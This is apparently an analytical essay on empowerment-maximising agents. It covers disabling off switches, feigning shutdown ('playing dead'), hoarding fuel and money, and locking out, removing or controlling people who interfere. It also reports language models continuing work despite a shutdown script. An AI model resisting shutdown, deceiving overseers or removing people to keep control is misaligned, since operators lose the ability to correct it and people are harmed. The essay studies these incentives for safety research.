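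The assumption that the agent has only one chance to disable the switch also matters. If it can instead do so at any time, in one step and with immediate effect, then an agent that waits can still use the first of its next five actions to disable the switch and reach any of 41 cells without risk. The 20 cells exactly five steps away leave no time for this, so the agent can reach them only about 90% of the time, and they add about as much empowerment as 15 cells it could reach reliably. Waiting therefore gives the equivalent of about 56 reliable outcomes, or 5.81 bits, and disabling the switch immediately gains only 0.12 bits instead of 0.57. If doing so also loses slightly more than 0.12 bits of options, a greedy maximiser will put it off, and because it faces the same comparison at every later step, it may never disable the switch.

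An empowerment maximiser may accept a risk of shutdown that an agent maximising its chance of survival would avoid. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect more empowerment to go with a greater capacity to avoid terminal states, but a greedy maximiser, which considers only the next step, can be an exception. For example, one place might offer five reliable outcomes at each step and no danger, while another offers nine outcomes and a 20% risk of permanent shutdown per step. One-step empowerment is 2.32 bits in the safe place and 2.54 in the dangerous one, so the greedy maximiser chooses the dangerous place and lasts five steps on average. A long-range planner with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 chooses the safe place, because its discounted total empowerment is 23.2 bits there and 9.1 in the dangerous place.

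### Conditions on the argument

An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only if shutdown falls within the period it considers. A greedy maximiser with a five-step horizon considers six steps, its next action and the five after it. If an operator will switch it off at step 20, it has no reason to interfere before step 14, so it won't disable the switch if its only chance to do so comes at step 10. A long-range planner may take that chance, because it also counts the empowerment of later states.

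An empowerment-maximising agent will avoid shutdown only if its forward model includes shutdown and it can affect whether that happens. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them. The 2% risk lowers the empowerment of every cell on the grid by the same amount, so an agent that models the switch but can't disable it has no reason to act differently.

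An agent's forward model may also include shutdown but treat it as temporary. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that in much of reinforcement learning, a terminal state simply resets the agent and its environment. An agent that learned its forward model under these conditions might predict a restart. Suppose it predicts that it will be off for two steps and then continue from the same cell. Within a five-step horizon, it can still move for three steps and reach 25 cells, so its empowerment is 4.64 bits. The pause reduces its empowerment by 1.29 bits, while permanent shutdown would remove all 5.93.

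Gunter and colleagues discuss a deceptive version of this, which they call playing dead, in which the agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can return. On the example grid, this could be a standby state with a fixed reading, from which the agent can wake itself in one step. The agent could stay in standby or wake and reach any of 41 cells in its four remaining steps, which makes 42 outcomes, or 5.39 bits. An observer might mistake standby for shutdown, but the agent would have almost as much empowerment as on open ground.

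An agent has a weaker reason to avoid shutdown if its sensors go on recording its lasting effects afterwards. Suppose an agent with a five-step horizon will certainly be shut down in three steps. If its sensor gives a fixed reading after shutdown, its empowerment is already zero, because none of its actions can affect that reading. But if a tracking system goes on reporting where the agent stopped, the agent can still choose among 25 final readings, which again gives 4.64 bits. Disabling the switch would raise its empowerment to 5.93 bits in both cases, so the tracking system reduces the gain from 5.93 bits to 1.29.

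### Switches that the agent controls or can predict

An off switch that only the agent can press increases its empowerment. On the example grid, the agent can reach 61 cells within five steps. The switch adds the "off" reading as a 62nd outcome, which raises empowerment from 5.93 to 5.95 bits. The agent therefore prefers to have the switch but never presses it, because it would have no empowerment once it was off.

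Shutdown by someone else can be almost as harmless if the agent can predict it. Suppose an operator presses the switch if and only if the agent steps on one marked cell. The agent loses that cell as an outcome but gains the "off" reading. If the marked cell lies directly in the agent's path, one or two cells behind it may also be too far to reach by going round. At least 59 outcomes remain, so the operator's rule reduces the agent's empowerment by at most 0.05 bits, compared with 0.57 for the random 2% risk. The agent keeps off the marked cell and has little reason to interfere with the switch. The reduction would be larger if the cell blocked the only way to a large part of the world.

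An empowerment maximiser has most reason to resist shutdown when the shutdown is arbitrary, and much less when its operator responds consistently to a known kind of misbehaviour. But operators want an off switch partly for problems that nobody has foreseen, and shutdowns for those problems are hard for the agent to predict.

### Shutdown theorems and requests

Thornley proves that any agent that satisfies six conditions will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing a shutdown button if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed. The proof assumes that the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to get someone to press it, and that these actions change only the probability of a press. Most of the conditions require consistency, such as preferring a better chance of a better outcome. One requires the agent to care only about the results of interfering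 with the button, not about the interference itself. A long-range planner that maximises expected empowerment satisfies all six because its score depends only on the states it reaches.

An empowerment maximiser has a preference about the shutdown button because shutdown has zero value for it. For other agents, a further theorem is needed to show that they would often care about the button. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those in which it finds more facts, from zero to five. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and if the agent's preferences are complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of them. In all the others, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

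Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. A greedy maximiser isn't patient, because it never accepts a worse next state to reach better ones later. It disables the switch in the grid example only because the next state's score includes the risk over the following five steps. With a one-step measuring horizon, it gains just 0.05 bits by disabling the switch. A long-range planner with the same one-step measuring horizon and γ = 0.99 gains much more, since the 2% risk cuts its discounted total from 232 bits to 76.

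To keep agents from resisting shutdown, Thornley suggests training them to have no preference between some outcomes. A pure empowerment maximiser would need a different objective to meet this condition, because empowerment ranks every state.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's result leaves out what happens after people ask an agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might likewise generally want to stay on but still shut down when asked. It could treat an urgent request as evidence that continuing would end in catastrophe, or care about respecting people's preferences.

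When asked to shut down, a pure empowerment maximiser gives no weight to people's preferences, and a catastrophe matters to it only if it reduces the agent's own empowerment. Even then, permanent shutdown would be no improvement, because it leaves the agent with zero empowerment, the lowest possible value. The request may strengthen the agent's reason to resist, because it is evidence that someone is about to use the off switch. If a request raises the agent's estimate of the risk of shutdown from 2% to 20% per step, its five-step empowerment with the switch intact falls from 5.36 bits to 1.94. Disabling the switch then gains it 3.99 bits instead of 0.57.

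Thorstad's point that avoiding shutdown is not the same as causing a catastrophe still applies. The zero-empowerment argument gives an agent a reason to stay on, but it doesn't show that the agent could defeat its operators or that it would do any harm afterwards.

### Lava in a block world

Salge and colleagues simulated a greedy maximiser in a small three-dimensional block world inspired by *Minecraft*. On each turn, the agent chooses one of twelve actions. It can move in four directions, pick up or place a block in six, do nothing, or destroy the block it is carrying. The only sensor reading that counts towards its empowerment is its position.

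The agent's empowerment is calculated over the next 15 steps. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ action sequences of that length, so the agent estimates the empowerment of each possible next state by simulating 1,000 random sequences and counting the different positions where they end. Salge and colleagues gave the agent an exact model of how the world works, so it can foresee the danger.

In this simulation, an agent next to a lava block dies, meaning that its move commands no longer have any effect. Every action sequence then ends in the same position, so the empowerment estimate is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. There is no separate penalty for dying. A fatal move can even add one position to the count, because the position sensor still registers where the agent died. The agent avoids such moves because it could no longer reach other positions afterwards.

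In the main survival experiment, the agent started in one corner of an 8 × 3 × 7 world and a lava block started in the opposite corner. The lava could spread to neighbouring blocks every five turns. At first it had little effect on the agent's behaviour. The available actions all led to states with roughly 55 to 65 reachable positions, so random variation in the sampling could determine which action the agent chose. From about turn 10, the lava cut more of the sampled sequences short, and the estimated number of reachable positions began to fall.

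The agents most often responded by placing a block at lava level and standing on it. Some of these islands stayed one block wide, and the agents on them did nothing for the rest of the run. Other agents dug a hole, sealed it above them and dug tunnels. Their estimated empowerment became very low just after they went underground, but they ended up with more room to move than the agents on islands. They left the ceiling intact, since removing a block would have let the lava in and reduced their empowerment to zero. A few agents saved part of the surface with a dam and a trench, usually by completing structures they had begun for other reasons.

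No agent died in about 50 trials. This result is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6%, but it shows that empowerment can produce varied and effective self-preservation without a reward for survival. In a related experiment, the agent built a bridge over a stream of lava and also didn't touch the lava. However, the lava was a simple threat because it didn't pursue the agent and followed fixed rules that the agent knew.

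### Keeping away from people

A safety mechanism can make an empowerment-maximising robot tend to avoid people, much as it would avoid lava. Salge and Polani calculated the empowerment of a simulated robot at different positions in a room that it shares with a person. The robot turns off whenever it is within a fixed distance of the person, so its empowerment in that zone is zero. Its empowerment is also lower near this zone, because the person might walk towards the robot and turn it off.

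Salge and Polani compared two assumptions about how the person would move over the next three steps. With the more accurate prediction, the contrast between good and bad positions was sharper, and the robot could stay closer to the person on the side they were walking away from. These results are calculated maps of which positions the robot would prefer, not observations of a robot that could also switch off its safety mechanism.

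Salge and Polani describe a companion character in a computer game, created by Guckelsberger and colleagues, that the player could kill with an arrow. The companion's forward model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, so the companion always avoided standing in the player's line of fire. When Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the model to assume that the player would never kill the companion, it became less inclined to flee, even though the player could still kill it.

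Salge and Polani present self-preservation as a benefit. They propose a robot's own empowerment as a stand-in for Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its existence unless this conflicts with protecting people or obeying them. Empowerment alone lacks that exception, so they combine it with two other quantities, the person's empowerment and the influence of the person's actions on the robot's sensors. This influence is slightly higher in a ring around the person, at the distance where the robot shuts down, because there the person can move towards the robot or away to decide whether it stops. A robot that also maximised this influence would have a reason to stay where someone could turn it off.

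Salge and Polani don't give the person's empowerment absolute priority, because it would then almost always override the other two kinds of empowerment. They leave open how to weight the three. In one game, a companion driven by a weighted sum of them saved itself first while the player took minor damage. Salge and Polani suggest that this may be in the player's interest, since the player keeps a living companion. They also conjecture that a robot maximising only human empowerment would protect itself if its horizon were long enough, since it can't help anyone once it has broken down.

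### Avoiding accidents and resisting operators

An empowerment-maximising agent treats lava and an operator who can shut it down the same way, because either could reduce its empowerment to zero. It prefers whichever available action best prevents this. The difference matters to its designers, who usually want a robot to avoid accidental destruction but also want to be able to turn it off.

The lava experiments show only that agents avoid accidents. In the robot maps and the game with the arrow, a person can stop the agent, and the agent's best response is to keep away. No agent in these simulations can disable an operator's switch, so the prediction that it would do so rests on the calculation.

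The behaviour closest to active resistance occurred in the game where the companion saved itself first. After escaping, the companion shot the enemy threatening the player and then the one threatening itself, thereby removing another agent that could have ended its empowerment. But its objective also included the player's empowerment, and it shot attackers, not operators trying to correct it.

Researchers have observed resistance to shutdown in language models, which are not empowerment maximisers. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would start a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered this to 2% for o3 and zero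 for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that the three models they tested stopped resisting when told exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The models had been told to finish a task that shutdown would interrupt, so the results fit confusion about instructions, or self-preservation as a means to finishing the task, better than a preference for empowerment.

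## Acquiring and hoarding resources

For an empowerment maximiser, a resource is anything it can possess that enlarges the set of sensor readings it can bring about within its measuring horizon. Fuel is a resource if the sensor measures position and the agent needs fuel to move. A gold bar is a resource only if the agent can use it to change something the sensor detects. In a noisy world, anything that makes control more reliable is also a resource. In the gust example, a coat heavy enough to stop gusts from moving the agent would raise its one-step empowerment from 1.37 bits to 2.32, even though the agent could reach no more cells than before.

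Acquiring a resource, hoarding it and taking it from someone else are different behaviours and need different premises. An agent acquires a resource if its forward model predicts that having it will add more options within the horizon than getting it will remove. Hoarding means keeping the resource without using it, so predicting it also requires the premise that using the resource would lower the agent's empowerment. Taking requires that someone else holds the resource, and that their resistance would not lower the agent's empowerment by more than the resource would raise it.

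### Fuel on the example grid

Suppose each move on the example grid burns one unit of fuel and waiting burns none. The sensor measures only position, and the horizon for measuring empowerment is five steps.

| Units of fuel | Cells within reach | Empowerment | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | – |
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 1.38 bits |
| 3 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 0.94 bits |
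| 4 | 41 | 5.36 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 6 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 0 bits |

Each unit of fuel up to the fifth adds more cells than the one before but fewer bits, because the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of outcomes. The first unit multiplies the number of outcomes by five, while the fifth multiplies it by only about 1.5. The sixth adds nothing because the agent couldn't burn it in time.

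If the agent can load any amount of fuel with its next action and will never get another chance, it loads at least five units and has no reason to load more. If it loads exactly five, it then stops moving, because waiting keeps its empowerment at 5.93 bits, while any move would leave it with four units and at most 5.36 bits. A greedy maximiser would use one of its last five units only if obstacles meant it could reach fewer cells from where it was than it could after moving.

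On open ground, the agent never burns those five units. A long-range planner with the same measuring horizon would keep them too, because no later state offers more than 5.93 bits to make up for the loss. This is hoarding in the sense defined above, but on a small scale. An agent carrying 100 units would be indifferent to burning 95 of them. With a 50-step measuring horizon, it would keep at least 50.

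A greedy maximiser can also fail to acquire a resource that is easy to get. Suppose it has three units of fuel and is two cells from a depot where it can always refill in one step. It can reach 25 cells on the fuel it has, and five more by going to the depot, refilling and using its last two steps to move on. That makes 30 cells, or 4.91 bits. If it moved one step closer to the depot, it would have two units left and could reach only 25 cells, or 4.64 bits. It therefore stays where it is, although two moves and a refill would raise its empowerment to 5.93 bits. A long-range planner with γ = 0.9 makes the trip, because its discounted total is 57.5 bits for going and 49.1 for staying.

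### Stocks without a ceiling

The agent stops at five units of fuel because its sensor reports only position and it can burn only one unit per step. Adding a fuel gauge to the sensor does not by itself remove this ceiling. With five units, the agent could reach 91 combinations of position and fuel level, which is 6.51 bits. More fuel would not increase that number, because the agent can't lower the gauge by more than five units within the horizon.

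If the agent can also discard any amount of fuel in one step, a larger stock gives it more fuel levels to choose from, and the ceiling disappears. As with the cliff, the agent benefits from having the option even if it never uses it.

A stock that makes new actions possible has the same effect, even if the agent's sensor reports only position. Suppose the agent can travel *v* cells along any path in one step by burning *v*² units of fuel. With more fuel, it can move faster and reach more cells.

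| Units of fuel | Position sensor, one cell per step | Position and fuel gauge, any amount discardable | Position sensor, fuel buys speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.93 bits | 7.19 bits | 5.93 bits |
| 20 | 5.93 bits | 9.57 bits | 7.79 bits |
| 500 | 5.93 bits | 14.32 bits | 12.32 bits |

With 500 units, the agent in the last column can reach 5,101 cells in five steps, as many as the ordinary agent can reach in 50.

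Even without a ceiling, returns diminish quickly. Doubling a large stock adds about one bit in either of these cases. With the fuel gauge, the eleventh unit adds 0.16 bits and the 1,001st adds 0.0014. The agent always prefers a larger stock, but the more it has, the less it will give up for another unit.

A bank balance is easy to read, its owner can spend almost any amount of it, and money makes new actions possible. An empowerment maximiser with access to a bank account would therefore plausibly keep accumulating money, as long as it had to give up little else to do so. This is a conjecture based on the grid calculations, and no one has shown it in a simulation of such an agent with money.

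### When someone else has the fuel

The objective contains no term for what other agents have. If the ordinary fuel agent has four units, it gains 0.57 bits from a fifth, whether it comes from the ground or from another agent's tank. Once it has five, it has no use for anyone else's fuel, so ten units are enough for two such agents to share without conflict.

Suppose instead that there are only eight units and one agent chooses first. It takes five and leaves three. Compared with an equal split, it gains 0.57 bits of empowerment and the other agent loses 0.71. An equal split would give the two agents more empowerment in total, but a selfish maximiser maximises only its own.

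Diminishing returns also make the agent cautious. For example, suppose the agent has four units and can try to take one from the other agent, but will lose one of its own if the attempt fails. Failure would lower its empowerment by 0.71 bits and success would raise it by only 0.57, so a greedy maximiser makes the attempt only if its chance of success is above about 55%.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents accumulate resources at others' expense, but this is about reward maximisers. The fuel example supports a similar claim about empowerment maximisers only when the resource is scarce compared with what the agent could use within its horizon. If there is no ceiling on that use, any finite supply is scarce in this sense. These calculations also leave out the effects of the other agent's actions on the first agent's readings, which could make the other agent's fuel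 supply matter for other reasons.

### What different bodies do with blocks

Whether an object is a resource can also depend on the agent's body. Salge and colleagues tested this in the block world where they had studied survival. They gave three agents different bodies but the same greedy controller and position sensor. One could climb a single block, one couldn't climb, and one could fly. Each agent started on top of five layers of earth in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, and took 1,000 actions.

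The flying agent usually dug down and destroyed the earth it picked up, because blocks only got in its way and it had to get rid of each one before it could pick up the next. It reliably cleared the middle of the world but often left the corners standing. Removing them would have added options, but not enough to make the agent leave the centre.

The climbing agent used the blocks to reach the upper levels. It usually dug down first and then built the earth into something like a staircase. The hole it had dug often served as a staircase as well. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which it stayed at the top of the stairs.

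The non-climbing agent usually left the world as it was. If it had dug a hole, it couldn't have climbed out. But its forward model included the possibility of digging down, so its empowerment was high partly because of underground positions that it would never visit. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure, sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return to where it started.

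Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each agent's world would offer the other two bodies. The climbing and flying agents each built a world that gave them more empowerment than it would have given the other. There were lucky exceptions, such as about a hundred turns when the climbing agent's half-finished world also suited a flying agent well. The non-climbing agent had less empowerment in its own world than either of the other two would have had there, though both had more in the worlds they had reshaped.

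These effects on other bodies are side effects, because no second agent was present and none of the three controllers accounted for one. If another agent had needed earth to build with, the flying agent would have destroyed its materials without gaining from that agent's loss. But Salge and colleagues point out that a second agent with a similar body could use the climbing agent's staircase and would immediately have more empowerment. Some of what an empowerment maximiser acquires may therefore be usable by others.

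### Picking up a block to build a bridge

In the clearest case of acquisition, a lava stream divided a small world in two, and a climbing agent started on the smaller side. Taking earth from right beside the stream would have been fatal, but the agent usually took a block from one cell further back, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed.

The agent only ever compared the states that its next action could lead to, although from the outside it seems to have planned to reach the other side. Salge and colleagues explain its behaviour as a series of local gains. The agent picks up the block because doing so gives it more options, as some of the 15-step sequences it then samples include placing the block and walking across. It later places the block because the finished bridge gives it even more options.

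As in the depot example, a greedy maximiser completes a sequence of this kind only if its estimated empowerment doesn't fall along the way, or if random variation in the estimates leads it to continue despite the fall. Building the bridge increased empowerment so much that nearly all the agents did it immediately. Their behaviour varied much more afterwards, when the remaining projects, such as stairs and holes, offered smaller gains.

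The agents in these experiments acquired blocks and reshaped their surroundings, but they could not accumulate anything because they could hold only one block. They also had no rivals. Salge and colleagues suggest letting the agent's sensor register the blocks around it, which they expect would give the agent reasons to build a wider variety of structures. By the same logic as the fuel gauge, this change might also give the agent a reason to surround itself with blocks that it could rearrange.

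### Stored energy and collected materials

To demonstrate hoarding, an experiment would need an empowerment-maximising agent and a store it could fill and then leave unused. The two closest studies each lack part of this setup, and neither shows hoarding, trade or a contest over resources.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated an empowerment maximiser that stores energy. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent has to visit a source to find out whether it has any. A meal adds 15 units of energy, up to a maximum of 30. The agent uses one unit every step, even if it stays still, and at zero energy it can no longer move. The measuring horizon is five steps, and the sensor reading includes the agent's position and energy.

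The agent went to one food source and stayed near it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to the short horizon, since the other source is eight steps away. The set-up suggests that the agent may also stay close because it can then eat and still have steps left to move on, which gives it more combinations of energy and position to choose from. It can reach a source within five steps from any cell, but if it starts four steps away and eats, it has to finish on the food or right next to it.

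Staying near a supply of food is not the same as hoarding it. Energy drains at a constant rate, so this agent can't preserve its reserve by keeping still, the way the agent on the example grid preserves its fuel. This agent also couldn't have built up a large reserve, and no other agent wanted the food.

In the same grid, an agent following the Maximum Occupancy Principle used its energy much more freely. This principle rewards an agent for the variety of what it goes on to do, whereas empowerment rewards it for what it could do. The agent travelled between the two sources about 13 times per thousand steps. It roamed widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. Both objectives give an agent a reason to acquire energy, but only the occupancy objective also gives it a direct reason to spend that energy on varied behaviour.

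The other study has larger inventories but no agent that maximises empowerment. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, recorded adults, children and artificial agents playing *Crafter*, a game similar to *Minecraft* in which players collect materials and make tools. Lidayan and colleagues estimated one-step empowerment from what happened during play. The state included the player's inventory, the object in front of them and any recent improvement in their health or other status. Each player's total was the sum of the estimates for all states.

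People who unlocked more of the game's achievements had higher totals. Totals also kept rising throughout play, while the diversity of states players had visited rose quickly and then levelled off. This fits the idea that collecting materials and tools gives a player more control.

However, adding up empowerment across states could produce much of this pattern by itself. Every new combination of materials counts as a new state with its own empowerment, and the method assigns low empowerment to anything the player hasn't tried. A player who collects and experiments more will therefore tend to have a higher total, even if no single state gives them more control than before. The artificial agents were rewarded for novelty, varied states or success in the game, so their behaviour is not evidence of what an empowerment maximiser would collect.

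Lidayan and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Brändle and colleagues (2023) that bears more directly on people's motives. The study used *Little Alchemy*, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, which can then allow further combinations. People seemed to prefer actions that would give them more possible actions later. This is some evidence that people value a stock for the options it opens up, though players of this game don't use up elements by combining them.

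### Access and tools in language-model agents

Researchers have also begun to estimate empowerment for language-model agents that browse websites and call software tools. These agents are not empowerment maximisers, but the estimates can show whether their empowerment rises when they gain access or tools.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method that works from text records of what agents saw and did. It estimates what they call effective empowerment rather than channel capacity. Effective empowerment is the information that an agent's action carries about a later state when the agent follows its usual policy. An agent that never varies its actions, like the one that always walks north, has zero effective empowerment, no matter how many other actions it could take.

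In one experiment, an agent had to log in to the administration panel of a simulated online shop before it could carry out its tasks. It had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o, when given a memory of its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did.

On average, typing valid login details had an estimated effective empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero because of approximation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, possibly because a valid username gives no access by itself. There were also only 22 invalid username entries.

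Gaining access coincided with higher values in this experiment, but that doesn't show that the model was seeking access for its own sake. It needed to log in to do its assigned work, and its instructions included the address of the page with the login details. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power.

Estimated empowerment was also high in a case where the agent gained no useful access. In tasks on a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in about 40% of its runs, mostly for the real Reddit site. It did badly at the tasks, but its estimated empowerment was comparable to that of better-performing models. Song and colleagues attribute this to the variety of outside pages it reached. In one sense the model had gained access to more of the world, but it seems to have visited those pages because it confused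 the copy with the real site, and the visits did not help with its tasks.

Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 as customer-service agents that used tools. In the airline version, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74, and so did performance. In the retail version, where all three models failed nearly every task, estimated empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. Because these messages depended on what the model had typed, the method counted them as influence over the environment.

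Song and colleagues suggest using such estimates to screen for agents that gain more access than their operators intended. This monitor might detect an unexpected login that nobody had listed in advance. The retail results suggest that it could also flag a model that had gained no new tools and was only making a wide range of errors.

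## Reducing the influence of other agents

Another agent can lower an empowerment maximiser's score without taking anything from it. If both act on the same part of the world, the maximiser's later sensor readings depend on both agents' actions. When the maximiser can't predict the other agent's actions, they add noise to the channel from its own actions to its sensors, like the gust of wind on the example grid. An empowerment maximiser therefore has a reason to reduce other agents' influence over the things it could otherwise control.

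### A switch that someone else can flip

Suppose an agent can set a switch to "up" or "down", and its sensor reports the position of the switch one step later. With nobody else around, its empowerment is 1 bit. Now a person sometimes reverses the switch before the sensor reads it, with a probability *q* that is the same for both positions. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel, and its capacity is

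$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

| Chance that the person reverses the switch | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.92 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

If the person reverses the agent's setting of the switch only 10% of the time, the agent loses almost half of its empowerment, because the reading doesn't show which settings were reversed. At 50%, the reading carries no information about the agent's choice.

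A person who reverses the switch every time leaves the agent with as much empowerment as someone who never interferes, because the agent can get "up" by choosing "down". In this example, the agent loses empowerment only when the person is unpredictable.

The person reduces the agent's empowerment only if they also interfere with something the agent affects. If the sensor also reports a second switch that only the person uses, the agent still has 1 bit of empowerment, however erratically the person flips that switch. An empowerment maximiser has no reason to stop human activities that don't disturb its own.

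Even predictable people can lower an agent's empowerment by making some outcomes unreachable. On the example grid, someone who stands still on a neighbouring cell blocks one of the agent's five actions. This lowers its one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2, as a railing in the same place would.

### What the agent can do about it

The agent can recover the lost 0.47 bits in several ways. To compare them, suppose the person is in the room 20% of the time and, when there, reverses the switch half the time, so the overall reversal rate is still 10%.

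| Response | Average empowerment |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.53 bits |
| Learn to tell when the person is in the room | 0.80 bits |
| Agree that the person has the switch to themselves every tenth step | 0.90 bits |
| Use another switch that the person can't reach | 1 bit |
| Lock the person out | 1 bit |
| Remove the person permanently | 1 bit |
| Add a sensor that records every reversal | 1 bit |
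| Get the person to leave this switch alone and work a second one on command | 2 bits |

If the agent can tell when the person is there, its empowerment is 1 bit when it is alone and 0 bits when the person is there, for an average of 0.80 bits. If it could predict each reversal, its empowerment would be the full 1 bit.

The formula measures only how much the sensor readings reveal about the agent's choice, so the extra sensor raises the agent's empowerment without giving it more control over the switch's final position. The person reverses the switch as often as before, but the two readings together reveal what the agent chose.

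An empowerment-maximising agent can score higher by controlling a person than by removing them, because a person who obeys its commands gives it another way to affect its environment. Its objective may therefore favour keeping people around if it can get them to do what it wants.

Different numbers would change the ranking, but the person's interests would still not count, because the objective has no term for them. Moving to another switch and removing the person both score 1 bit, although most people would consider them very different. Only their effects on the agent's own empowerment could break the tie, such as the risk that the person fights back or that others shut the agent down.

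Very small differences in empowerment can also determine whether the agent chooses a considerate method or an inconsiderate one. If the agent asks the person to leave the switch alone and they are 90% likely to comply, its expected empowerment is 0.95 bits. Locking the door is certain to work and gives 1 bit, so the agent locks the door.

How far ahead the agent plans affects its choice between temporary and permanent methods. Suppose the lock lasts ten steps and can't be renewed. A greedy maximiser with a one-step measuring horizon is indifferent between locking the person out and removing them. A long-range planner with γ = 0.99 prefers removal, which gives a discounted total of 100 bits, compared with 57.6 for the lock.

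### Sharing control

In the examples so far, only one side was maximising empowerment. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource, because when one agent controls it fully, the other has no control over it.

Suppose two empowerment maximisers both set the same switch at every step, and chance decides whose setting stands. Neither can predict the other's choice, and their sensors show only the position of the switch. Each agent finds the switch in the position it didn't choose 25% of the time, so each has 0.19 bits of empowerment. If they take turns, each has 1 bit on its own turns and none on the other's, an average of 0.5.

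Both agents gain from taking turns, so empowerment maximisers can have a reason to cooperate even though neither cares about the other. But sole control would give one agent 1 bit and the other nothing. An agent that could fight for sole control, and would have no control if it lost, would prefer fighting to taking turns if its chance of winning was above 50%.

### Keeping away from an unpredictable agent

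In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) tested whether empowerment maximisers avoid agents they can't predict. The two agents were discs with a radius of 15 centimetres on a flat, open surface. At each one-second step, an agent could turn up to 45 degrees in either direction and then accelerated at a fixed rate. The discs bounced apart if they touched.

The first agent initially headed north-east, and the second, placed on the north-east side of the area, faced south-west. Across three conditions, the second agent turned at random at every step, moved in a straight line that the first agent's forward model predicted correctly, or stayed fixed in place. Salge and colleagues calculated the first agent's four-step empowerment from many starting positions, using its position and velocity after the fourth step as the sensor reading. They simulated all 625 four-step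 sequences, with five possible turns at each step, ten times each, and estimated the channel capacity by approximating the channel as linear with Gaussian noise.

Empowerment was constant where the agents were too far apart to collide. Where a collision was possible but avoidable, the randomly moving agent reduced empowerment substantially, while the predictable and fixed agents reduced it only slightly. Salge and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from the other agent's unpredictability, as in the switch example. When the two discs started out overlapping, contact could increase the first agent's empowerment, because the agent gained speed from the rebound and could partly control where it went.

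The first agent then acted as a greedy maximiser, choosing among five turns at each step. Most of its paths ended in a collision when the second agent moved in a straight line, but only three did when the second agent moved at random. The first agent avoided collisions only when it couldn't predict their outcome.

A designer could make the agent avoid all collisions by altering its forward model to predict that the agent would break down on contact. Salge and colleagues suggest this as a way to steer such agents without adding an explicit goal. They speculate that an agent in a crowded street, with separate models of different people, would keep further away from those it found harder to predict.

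Salge and Polani expect that a maximiser that is still learning might at first avoid other agents, because their unfamiliar behaviour looks like noise to it. Salge and colleagues speculate that a longer horizon could reverse this, because spending time with another agent now might make that agent easier to predict later. A greedy maximiser with a fixed forward model can't anticipate that benefit, and the experiment didn't include learning.

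### The game companion and its trust in the player

The game companion that treated the player as a threat comes from Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. They wanted a computer-controlled ally that would behave sensibly in any game without hand-written rules. Their test game was a simple dungeon in which the player, companion and enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait.

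The companion maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), the companion's influence on the player's sensor (0.3) and its own empowerment (0.2), with a two-step horizon. To score an action, it averaged over everything the player might do next, including shooting the companion.

The companion tended to keep out of the player's line of fire, which Guckelsberger and colleagues considered unnatural for an ally. They therefore added a "trust function", which excludes from the average any player action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero.

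The trust function changes only the forward model. It makes the companion more willing to stay near the player but no more concerned for the player, and it would endanger the companion if the player turned hostile. It covers only actions that could kill the companion in a single turn, so the player's less drastic interference still counts as noise.

The other terms of the objective account for much of the companion's considerate behaviour. The player's empowerment falls when the companion blocks their way, so the companion preferred cells diagonal to the player, where it was close but not in the way. An agent that maximised only its own empowerment would have had no reason to make room unless doing so also helped it.

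*New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (Guckelsberger et al., 2018) describes game opponents that choose actions to increase their own empowerment and decrease the player's. These opponents may harm the player even when they gain no control by doing so. For example, if the player has a lamp that the opponent can neither perceive nor use, breaking it lowers the player's empowerment and leaves the opponent's unchanged. An agent that maximises only its own empowerment would be indifferent to the lamp, so the behaviour of these opponents is not evidence that maximising one's own empowerment leads to hostility.

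### Groups of empowerment maximisers

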